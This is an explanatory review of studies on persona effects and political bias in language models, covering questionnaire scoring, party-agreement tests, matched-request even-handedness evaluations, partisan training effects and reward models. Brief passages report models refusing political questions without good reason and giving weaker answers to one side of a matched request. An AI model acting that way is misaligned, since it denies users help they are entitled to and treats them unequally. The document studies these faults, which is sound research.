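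In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every personality condition raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. Every condition also lowered the average score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and the largest drop was 39.5 points, for low extraversion. Since high and low versions of the same trait moved the scores in the same direction, much of the change probably came from the interference with the neurons itself, and only the differences between conditions can be attributed to personality. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were close to noise at 14 billion parameters.

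In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave the persona to the user, describing the person seeking help as, for example, a junior developer who is an Indian woman. They combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience into 18 personas, and asked for solutions to 1,055 programming problems. A junior developer might reasonably want simpler code, but every user wants code that passes its tests.

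Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.58% of the problems with no persona and 66.04% on average with one. It scored lower with all 18 personas, but only one drop was significant after correction for multiple tests. As an Indian non-binary junior developer, Gemini solved 40 problems that it had failed without the persona and failed 78 that it had solved. These drops are far smaller than those in ChatGPT-3.5, but the model, the task and the kind of persona all differ, so the comparison doesn't show a trend. *From Single to Societal* (2025) also reports fairly stable accuracy across demographic personas on GPQA, a set of expert-level questions, with a gap of only 2.2% between genders for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

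The second model in the coding study, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 36.68% of the problems with no persona and an average of 41.20% with one, and all 18 gains were significant. But fewer of its outputs were cut off by a length limit when it had a persona, about 203 on average compared with 275 without one. The accuracy figures appear to be shares of all 1,055 problems, which would count unfinished outputs as failures. Among finished outputs, the success rates would be about 50% without a persona and 51% with one, so little of the gain would remain.

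### Why one measurement may not predict another

These effects differ by model as well as by persona. ChatGPT-3.5 had a very large disability gap and little difference between genders. Llama 2, which Gupta and colleagues also tested, had a much smaller disability gap, but its accuracy differed significantly between two gender personas on 13 datasets. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a measurement on one model or prompt helps predict the result on another.

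They asked questions with two possible answers, A and B, and converted the model's probabilities into log odds. For a question q and a persona prompt P,

z(q, P) = log p(A | q, P) − log p(B | q, P).

The persona effect is the difference between two prompts that are identical except for one attribute:

d = z(q, P₁) − z(q, P₂).

Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.8 when the persona likes risk and 0.5 when it avoids risk. The log odds are log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so d ≈ 1.39. If d is zero, the attribute made no difference. When the model is nearly certain, the probabilities can hardly move, but the log odds can still show a change.

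Zhou and colleagues measured these effects for 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training. They then looked for a multiplier, or gain, that converts the effect before training into the effect after it. If the same gain fit every attribute and task, training would scale all persona effects by the same factor. In one model, OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

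They took the pattern of gains from one pair, adjusted its overall strength, and used it to predict another pair. In 40 of 42 such transfers, the pattern predicted worse than a single gain fitted to the new pair, and in 29 the difference was significant. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but added no significant benefit. So knowing how training had changed the effect of age or gender in one model was little help in predicting the change in another.

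Some information did carry over. The researchers also predicted persona effects in one trained model directly from those in another, and scored the predictions with

Q² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared size of the effects),

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no effect at all. The median was 0.47. Simply rescaling the effects in the target's own untrained version gave 0.62 to 0.79. A result from another model is therefore better than nothing, but a poor substitute for testing the model in question.

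Rewording the prompt caused problems even within a single model. After the wording changed, new estimates performed better than the old ones in all six models tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt caused smaller problems. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) gives a simple example in which Gemma 3 27B answered a question about a non-binary user differently depending on whether the prompt used "The user is" or "I am".

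Zhou and colleagues measured opinions, decisions and social judgements in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't directly show how a loss of accuracy transfers. They also found that, in models without further training, the effect of a trait placed inside a full personal profile was only 2% to 10% as strong as when the trait was presented alone. The personas in *Bias Runs Deep* were mostly a single phrase, so a longer description of the same person could produce a very different drop in accuracy.

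## What it means for a language model to lean left or right

Many language models favour one side of political disputes even when no prompt assigns them a persona. Researchers use "political bias" for at least four things. A model may state left-wing or right-wing opinions when asked. It may side with one party when it has to accept or reject real proposals. It may give a better answer to a request from one side than to the matching request from the other. Or it may make partisan errors in a task that has right answers, as Feng and colleagues found in 2023 when they built hate speech and misinformation detectors from models trained on partisan text. The next section covers these errors, which need a different kind of experiment.

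These tendencies don't always occur together. A model might say that it supports a higher minimum wage and still write equally good essays for and against one, as a professional speechwriter could. Another might decline to give any opinion and then write a much weaker essay for one side. A questionnaire would detect a leaning only in the first model, although the second model's weak essay does more harm to the person who asked for it.

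### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001 and consists of 62 statements, such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers". The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The economic total runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and the social total from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

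The website keeps the points secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked them out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and finding the weights that reproduced the scores. Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

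Feng and colleagues scored 14 models on this test. Some of the older models could not reliably answer multiple-choice questions, so the researchers had to infer their answers. For models such as BERT, which predict a missing word in a sentence, the prompt quoted the statement and continued "I … with this statement", with a gap for the verb. The researchers took the ten most probable words for the gap and added up the probabilities of words of agreement, such as "endorse", and words of disagreement, such as "oppose". If the total for agreement was more than 0.3 higher than the total for disagreement, they recorded "strongly agree". They recorded a smaller lead as "agree".

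Models that generate text wrote ten responses to each statement. Another model, a stance detector, then judged whether each response agreed or disagreed with the statement. Feng and colleagues checked 110 responses by hand and found that the detector had correctly classified 97% of those that took a clear stance.

The 14 models fell across all four quadrants. BERT and its variants were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models. Even versions of GPT-3 differed, with Ada rejecting the statement about mothers and Davinci agreeing with it. On average, the models were 2.97 points from zero on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic axis. Feng and colleagues took this to mean that models have a stronger bias on social issues.

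A mere tendency to agree or disagree could also account for part of the difference between 2.97 and 0.87, because of how the answers are scored. Agreement moves the economic score left on nine statements and right on the other nine, so agreeing with everything has no net effect. On the social axis the split is 12 to 31, so agreeing with everything shifts the score. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model answering "strongly disagree" throughout would score zero on the economic axis but land 4.36 points from the centre on the social one.

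Most later chat models fall in a single quadrant, left on economics and libertarian on social questions. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and all eight fell in this quadrant. The researchers allowed only "agree" and "disagree" as answers and used their own scale, from −1 to 1. Economic scores ran from −0.567 to −0.917, and social scores from −0.254 to −0.814. A score of −0.917 means about 96% of the answers were left-wing, if left-wing and right-wing statements count equally.

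The choice of models probably explains much of the difference from the 2023 results. Feng and colleagues included BERT, GPT-2 and other models without instruction tuning, whereas Löhr and colleagues tested models built to follow requests.

### What the questionnaire picks up besides politics

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that the Political Compass Test has little documentation of how its creators developed the statements or whom they tested them on. Some statements are loaded, and others seem irrelevant, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." The researchers therefore combined the test with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, for a total of 89 statements.

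Each statement appeared in its original wording, in a paraphrase, and reversed to take the opposite side. Ten ways of asking, three runs of each prompt and 11 models produced 88,110 responses in total. Faulborn and colleagues first tried the stance detector from the 2023 study, but it performed poorly on these responses, so they trained a better one and discarded the third of the data on which the new detector was uncertain.

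For statements on one side of politics, let A be the number of responses that agree, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. The bias towards that side is

Bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N),

and the overall score is

(Bias towards the right − Bias towards the left) / 2,

which runs from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and is neutral on 20. Its bias towards the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30 of 100 right-wing statements, disagrees with 50 and is neutral on 20, its bias towards the right is −0.2, and its overall score is −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score 1 for each side and 0 overall, so this formula does not mistake a habit of agreeing for a leaning.

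None of the 11 models was clearly on the right. Models without instruction tuning scored close to zero, and their tuned versions scored further left. GPT-4 was near the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, more so on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. The models ranked similarly on the two questionnaires, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones.

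Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models. Their findings show only that the two questionnaires give different results, and the reason to trust the World Values Survey more is that it is better documented. But the findings do show how much a model's answers can depend on how an issue is framed. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work "should not expect society's support", and also that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama 2 7B, without instruction tuning, leaned moderately left when asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when asked to "please respond".

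A second criticism is that the scores do not behave like a political outlook. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave four small chat models further training on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and collected 2,693 test results. Prompt wording and the extra training affected the scores, while settings such as temperature hardly did.

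Neutral text moved the scores about as often as political text. The economic score shifted significantly in 11 of 16 comparisons with each kind of text. The social score did so in 15 of 16 with neutral text and 13 of 16 with political text. Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Their count does not include the direction of each shift, so political text may still move a model towards the views in that text. But a changed score alone does not show that a model has learned new politics.

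Debevc and colleagues dealt with the instability by averaging each of eight open models' results over 300 sampled combinations of language (14 in all), instructions, answer labels and other details. They also reversed the order of the answers and of their labels, so that a model that always picked the first option would average zero.

The larger models still leaned left and libertarian. Gemma 3 27B gave the left-wing answer to 71% of the economic statements and the libertarian answer to 70% of the social ones, where chance is 50%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored exactly 50% on both and landed near the centre of the compass. Its answers had no detectable connection with the content of the statements, so its central position does not reflect moderate views.

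A model can also lean one way and still score near zero if it expresses that leaning mildly. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%. The share of left-wing answers fell only from 71% to 64%, so the instruction softened the model's answers much more than it balanced them.

The size of the leaning still depended on the set-up. Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A sentence telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a bigger effect when models wrote an answer before choosing an option, moving the social score towards the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points in all 12 model variants. The largest of these shifts is about as large as the average social score that Feng and colleagues reported.

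The direction of language models' political lean is much better established than its size. Instruction-tuned models lean left on two different questionnaires, and the larger ones still do when their results are averaged over many languages and wordings. A statement such as "this model is three points left of centre" means little without the exact prompt, and a small model's lean may be too weak to measure.

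### Which parties a model agrees with

Another approach compares models with real parties, whose positions are known. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Users respond to 38 statements with yes, neutral or no, and the guide compares their answers with the parties' official ones. An identical answer scores 1 point, an answer one step away scores 0.5, and an opposite answer scores 0. The average over all statements is the user's agreement with the party.

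To place a model between left and right, Exler and colleagues gave it an imaginary parliament, with seats divided according to its agreement with each party. They then averaged the positions of the seats, with Die Linke at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. Suppose a model agrees 70% with each of the three parties furthest to the left, 50% with the CDU/CSU and 40% with the AfD. Its position is

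(−70 − 35 + 0 + 25 + 40) / 300 ≈ −0.13,

or 13% to the left. The score stays small because even the party that the model agrees with least receives plenty of seats.

Every model leaned left, by an average of 13.5% with the German statements and 15.0% with English translations. Individual answers changed far more between languages than the averages did. Simplescaling S1, for example, answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English.

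Larger models leaned further left, with the largest at 22% and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters at 9%. The larger models' opinions may be no more extreme, though. If small models answer less consistently, as Debevc and colleagues found on the Political Compass Test, noise would pull the small models' scores towards zero. Faulborn and colleagues found that size had little effect among the instruction-tuned Llama and Falcon models they tested.

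The zero point is a problem here too. Exler and colleagues report that the real Bundestag was 37% to the right on the same scale. That figure appears too high, since the seats the five parties won in February 2025 (64, 120, 85, 208 and 152, from left to right) give about 21%. With either figure, a model that scored zero would be well to the left of the elected parliament.

A voting guide also depends on someone's choice of statements. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used motions that parliaments had voted on, with 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the persuasive preambles, asked models to vote for or against each proposal, and compared the models' votes with the parties' votes. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several open models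 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was close to the best available in 2026.

In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with those of parties on the left and least with those of right-wing conservative and far-right parties. Rewording the instruction changed some votes, especially in smaller models, but not this overall pattern. The motions cover the ordinary business of parliament, so the result is good evidence that the leaning does not come from a few provocative statements.

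This method can confuse a habit of agreeing with ideology. A model that supports most proposals will agree with whichever parties vote for most proposals, and the main test did not include reversed motions to separate the two. Chen and colleagues also estimated where the models would fall on the 0-to-10 economic and cultural scales that political scientists use to rate parties. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one. These scores are close to the middle, and the cultural ones are nearer to the Christian Democrats than to the Greens. The phrase "left of centre on economics" fits the Dutch results better than the paper's general description of models as "liberal-progressive".

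The same study included a test that does not depend on where the centre is. Chen and colleagues kept each motion's text the same but told the model which party had proposed it. Their Entity Bias Index is the percentage of motions the model supports when the party is named, minus the percentage it supports when no party is named. If a model supports 60 of 100 anonymous motions but only 45 when they supposedly come from Vox, its index for Vox is −15%. Right-wing parties tended to have the clearest negative scores, particularly with GPT-4o mini. Exceptions included Mistral 7B, which became less supportive of motions when almost any Norwegian party was named.

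### Matching requests from two sides

The same idea applies to ordinary requests. In an invented example, one user writes "Argue that the minimum wage should be raised", and another writes "Argue that the minimum wage should not be raised". The model answers the first with three paragraphs on household income, staff turnover and research on employment, and ends by conceding that some small firms might cut hours. It answers the second with "Although many experts disagree", followed by four short bullet points without evidence.

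The model refused neither request, and both replies make an argument and acknowledge the other side. But one user received a developed case with evidence and the other received a bulleted list, so the pair fails a test of equal treatment. Someone who saw only the list might think the model was just being brief, but comparing the two replies reveals the failure.

This kind of bias matters more than stated opinions in a model that judges debates. A judge can hold a view on the minimum wage and still be fair, as long as it gives equally good arguments equal credit.

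Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents a large test of this type, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Anthropic defines even-handedness as similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two replies to a pair. It also counts how often models acknowledge opposing views and how often they refuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper came out while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

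| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The differences among the top four are small. The five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Models could be even-handed without mentioning the other side very often. Opus 4.1 mentioned it in 46% of its replies, more than any other model, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic corrected the Sonnet figure from 28% eleven days after publication.

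Sonnet 4.5 graded its own replies as well as its competitors', so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs passed. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

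Anthropic has since tested how often its models search the web when asked about elections. In an April 2026 update, it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterms, respectively. These figures don't measure political lean, because an up-to-date answer can still be one-sided.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores replies one at a time. About 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, and looks for five faults:

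- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without good reason

Among the older models, o3 had bias scores of up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

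That asymmetry may come partly from the questions, which are not equivalent. On immigration, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. The first is about people's motives and the second is about a policy, so the replies should differ even if the model has no leaning. Grading replies separately would also miss the bias in the minimum wage example, because each user asked for a one-sided argument and the bias is the difference in how well the model carried out the two requests.

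OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But that total includes responses about recipes, computer code and everything else people ask about. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses the most strictly matched prompts, drawn from international law. In each of its 61 scenarios, one country commits an act such as a war crime against another. A second version swaps the two countries' names and keeps the year, the invented place names and all other facts the same. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity, defended the aggressor or defended the target. An LLM judge compared the two replies in each of 5,600 pairs and gave up to three points for unequal treatment in each of five areas, including loaded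 language and the assignment of blame.

Two long replies always differ somewhat, so the raw score, from 0 to 15, is hard to interpret by itself. Abboud and colleagues therefore included control pairs, some of fictional countries and some of countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in tension or conflict less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B.

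Much of Qwen3.5 122B's score came from rejecting the scenario's premise for one country but accepting it for the other, which it did in 22.3% of the pairs with tense or hostile countries. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest overall score, partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but unhelpful. These results don't show whether a model leans left or right. A model could score at the exact centre of the Political Compass and still call one country's attack an invasion and another's a security operation.

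### What should count as neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that no position is fully neutral, but developers still have to choose which standard to approximate. Equal treatment is practical because nobody has to locate the political centre to apply it. For example, Anthropic did not need to decide what the minimum wage should be to check whether a model argued both sides equally well. Equal treatment is also respectful to users, because people on either side can expect the same help in making up their own minds.

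The hard part of this test is deciding which requests match. OpenAI's immigration questions show how easily two prompts can differ in more than their politics, and pairs that set Democrats against Republicans leave out everyone who is neither. A model can also pass by treating both sides equally badly, for example by giving four bare bullet points for each side of the minimum wage debate.

The median voter has half the electorate to their left and half to their right. The best argument for using this voter's views as the neutral point is that a company has no democratic mandate to pull a country in either direction, and voters have a better claim than engineers to say where the middle is. Public perception gives this argument some support. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which Democrats as well as Republicans perceived a left-leaning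 slant in models' answers on contentious topics, which makes the complaint hard to dismiss as partisan.

The median opinion among voters differs by country and issue, and it changes over time. A model that stated the median opinion to everyone would still be promoting one opinion. Voters can also be wrong about matters of fact, and a model should not repeat a mistake just because it is popular.

Accuracy is the strongest standard where a dispute has a factual answer. Suppose one party says that burglary has risen, the other says that it has fallen, and reliable figures show a fall. A model that gave the two claims equal support would look balanced but mislead its users. An accurate answer may favour one party on a particular question without being biased. In its guidelines, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be accurate on every topic and to offer multiple perspectives where empirical or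 moral consensus is lacking.

However, accuracy cannot settle questions of value, such as whether a mother's first duty is to her home. A reply can also contain only true statements and still leave out everything that helps one side. It makes sense to put accuracy first, treat both sides equally where the facts leave a question open, and use the median voter only to describe where a model stands, not to set where it should stand. In the minimum wage example, both essays should report the employment research honestly, and each should make the best case that the research allows.

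## Where political leaning comes from and how it affects classification

A language model can pick up a political leaning from its training text, and that leaning can change which mistakes the model makes. Feng and colleagues showed both effects in a 2023 experiment with partisan text. The experiment doesn't settle where current chatbots get their leanings, because developers train them in several stages and researchers disagree about which stage matters most.

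### Further training on partisan text

The experiment used two older models, RoBERTa (which fills gaps in sentences) and GPT-2 (which continues text). Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of each on six collections of text, from the left, centre and right of both news and Reddit. The "centre" Reddit posts came from forums that were not about politics. The researchers also filtered out text likely to be hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

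Left-wing text generally moved the models' Political Compass scores towards the left or libertarian end, and right-wing text generally moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were small. Later work found that even neutral text can move these scores, so the direction of the shifts is better evidence than their size.

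The researchers also tried, without success, to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for longer. The economic scores stayed near the centre, and the social scores changed somewhat but did not move towards 10 or −10. That is mildly reassuring, although Feng and colleagues warn that someone with a better method might succeed.

### Errors that an average hides

Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions (left and right, news and Reddit) as classifiers, once to detect hate speech and once to detect false political claims. They used the same labelled examples for all five models. The four partisan versions differed only in the partisan text they had been trained on earlier.

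Overall accuracy hardly changed. On one of the two hate speech datasets, all five models scored between 88.34% and 88.78%. On misinformation, the original model scored 88.80%, the left-wing news version 88.61% and the right-wing Reddit version 86.01%, which was the largest drop.

The models differed more on individual target groups. On hate speech against Black people, the left-wing news model scored 89.93% and the right-wing news model 88.81%. On hate speech against Christians, they scored 87.82% and 89.62%, respectively. Their averages over the two groups are 88.9% and 89.2%, which hides most of the difference because each model did better on one group.

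Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and that right-leaning models tend to be better when the targets are men or White people. There are exceptions, such as the right-wing Reddit model, which scored lowest of the four models on hate speech against men.

The conclusion also depends on which errors matter. The right-wing Reddit model caught 87.39% of the hate speech against Black people, and the left-wing news model caught 84.67%. The left-wing news model still had the better overall score because it raised fewer false alarms. About 18% of the posts it flagged were not hate speech, compared with 24% for the right-wing Reddit model. A moderator who mainly wanted to protect Black users from abuse might therefore prefer the right-wing Reddit model despite its lower score. The right-wing news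 model caught 81.69% of the hate speech against Christians and the left-wing news model caught 74.08%, with almost equal rates of false alarms.

When classifying misinformation, the models were more lenient towards their own political side. Both left-leaning models accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, and both right-leaning models rejected it. The results were reversed for a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime. The figures for individual news sources are less reliable than these examples suggest. For National Review, the models' precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct) was always either 90.00% or 81.82%. These look like 9 out of 10 and 9 out of 11, so one claim could change the result by several points.

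Feng and colleagues also combined partisan models into an ensemble, which reached 90.88% accuracy on misinformation, compared with 88.61% for the best single partisan model. However, a developer has to train and run several models, and people may have to settle the models' disagreements. The study compared the ensemble only with single models. Since combining models often improves accuracy, the gain may have little to do with political variety. The reported gains are in overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the ensemble treated the target groups more equally.

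### How predictable each party's text is

The RoBERTa experiment shows that pretraining text can create a leaning. To find out whether pretraining explains the leaning of newer models, researchers need to test base models, which have had no instruction tuning and often answer questionnaires badly. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) instead measures how well models predict what parties have written and said.

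Their main measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens, to which the model gives probability P(t),

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)).

If a model gives every token in a speech a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

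Lerner and Yvon call a model fair if its perplexity is the same for every party. They tested five base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. In one test, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how predictable their manifestos were, adjusting for length in characters. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so equal treatment would give each an average of 2. With the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, social democratic parties averaged 3.3 and nationalist and radical right parties 0.4.

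Instruction tuning hardly changed these patterns. On speeches from the European Parliament, base and tuned models' perplexities across political groups had a correlation of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the other models. After tuning, Gemma's perplexity rose from 36.5 to 157.3 for the Socialists and from 45.1 to 210.5 for members outside any group. Tuning made every group's speeches much less predictable but kept the groups in nearly the same order. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unequal treatment comes from pretraining.

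Groups with higher perplexity also tended to get worse translations, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.88 depending on the model and the quality measure. Each correlation was calculated from only eight groups.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, not whether the model agrees with it. A slogan that has appeared in thousands of news reports can be very easy for a model to predict even if the model rejects it when asked. The European results also don't consistently follow the order of the groups from left to right. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity was 17.7 for the Socialists, 21.0 for the Greens and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a group to the right of the conservatives.

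The definition of fairness is also doubtful, because some parties write more predictable prose than others. A party that repeats stock phrases would have low perplexity under any good model. Some of the 0.99 correlation may arise because sentences full of unusual names are hard to predict both before and after tuning.

### Why questionnaires point to instruction tuning

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where political leaning comes from. They gave questions from a large US election survey to base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and placed the answers on the same scale as real voters' answers. In the 2022 survey, Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on this scale and Strong Republicans about 4.2.

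The base models mostly scored near the centre, and the tuned ones scored close to the Strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, tuning moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points and Falcon 3 by 2.9. Llama 3.1 70B moved only 1.0 point, partly because its base version was already left of centre at −1.73. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the leaning or greatly amplifies it. Faulborn and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models leaned further left.

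A base model, like the smallest Gemma model on the Political Compass Test, may score near zero because its answers are poor. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that base models often write incoherent text or ignore instructions. Tuning could then seem to create a leaning when it had only made the model answer properly.

Aldahoul and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by asking every question with the options in both orders. They dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. The remaining three usually gave the same answer in both orders, so they weren't answering at random. But their answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative, which could mean that the models were politically moderate or that they understood the questions poorly.

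In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from six open training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six.

| Training stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (four datasets) | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Instruction examples for OLMo 3 | 6.3 |
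| Preference data for OLMo 3 | 4.5 |

Political text made up a smaller share of the tuning data than of the pretraining data, but it was more one-sided. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. In OLMo 3, the only model with data available for every stage, the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base version, and tuning mostly strengthened stances that the base version had.

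Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. It also links a model only weakly to its own data, because the stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. OLMo's answers would probably match another model's training text almost as well.

Both sides of the dispute can be right, because their tests measure different probabilities. For example, a base model asked whether to raise the minimum wage might give "Support" a probability of 0.52 and "Oppose" 0.48. If tuning changed these to 0.95 and 0.05, the questionnaire would record a large move to the left. But tuning may have had little effect on how well the model predicts the next word of a nationalist manifesto, so the ranking of parties by perplexity could stay the same.

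The most likely explanation is that a model learns to reproduce many political viewpoints in pretraining, some better than others, and that tuning strongly affects which one it uses to answer a question. There is good evidence that models shift to the left during tuning, but the size of the shift is uncertain because base models are hard to question.

### Reward models and preference data

One possible source of the shift is the reward model, which is trained on people's choices between responses to score new ones. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, so a political tilt in the reward model could pass to the chatbot.

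*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on matching topics. Three open reward models gave the left-wing statements higher average scores, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Exler and colleagues similarly found that larger chat models leaned further left.

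The people who supplied the preferences are an obvious possible source of the political leaning. To remove their influence, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as school science questions, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the models still scored left-wing statements higher on average than right-wing ones.

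The models' left-wing lean does not establish that left-wing views are more often correct. On taxes, both the ordinary reward models and the truth-trained ones favoured the right-wing statements. GPT-3.5 wrote all the statement pairs and may have phrased one side's views more convincingly. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the lean.

A reward model can also inherit values from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from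 both families on identical data. This shows that preference training doesn't wipe out the values a model learned earlier, although the difference between love and freedom isn't one between left and right.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) complicates the idea that reward models lean left. Elle compared seven of them with US opinion surveys and found that they best matched people from the South with less formal education, and poorly matched groups with more extreme ideologies. Fulay and colleagues also tested two of the seven, UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Elle converted a model's scores for all the answers to a question into a distribution of opinion, so a model that scored every answer about the same would resemble a divided group, even if it slightly preferred the left-wing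 answer each time.

Wherever a model's political leaning comes from, later training can change how it treats the two sides. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B further on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding helpful answers and, on half the prompts, balanced framing as well. On matched requests, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism, the model's score for even treatment in tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. The best commercial model they tested scored 47.4%.

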